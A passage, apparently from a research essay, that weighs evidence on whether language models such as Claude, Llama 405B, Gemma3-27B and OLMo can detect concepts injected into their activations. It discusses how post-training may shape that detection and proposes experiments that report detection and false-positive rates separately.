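The researcher whose replication on Llama 405B failed suspects that Claude succeeds because of Anthropic's post-training, probably because of how it shapes the assistant's character. The Gemma and OLMo results make this plausible. Post-training made a difference of 41 points in one network, and two released instruct models of about the same size, Gemma3-27B and OLMo-3.1-32B, differ greatly in detection.

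The failed replication is weak evidence that only Claude can detect injected concepts, since the replication left out the earlier layers where Lederman and Mahowald found most of Llama's detections. Gemma3-27B has had none of Anthropic's post-training and probably passes a standard like Lindsey's about as often as Opus 4.1, so the ability is not unique to Claude.

The replication also proposes that Anthropic's training may have weakened the gates that stop other models from reporting what they detect. In Gemma, though, post-training strengthened the gates and improved detection. Permanently weakened gates might also make a model claim detection more often on control trials, which the Claude production models never did. Nobody outside Anthropic can look for these gates in Claude.

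A more direct test would keep the network fixed and train a single vector on Llama 405B, with injections near layer 30, to see whether Meta's post-training left an ability unused. If detection of new concepts rose steeply without false positives, Llama's low scores would reflect what it reports rather than what it can detect. If detection did not rise, the explanation based on post-training would gain some support, but differences in pretraining could still be the cause. Only Anthropic can run the matching experiment on Claude, by giving Lindsey's test to one model after each stage of its post-training and publishing the detection and false-positive rates separately.
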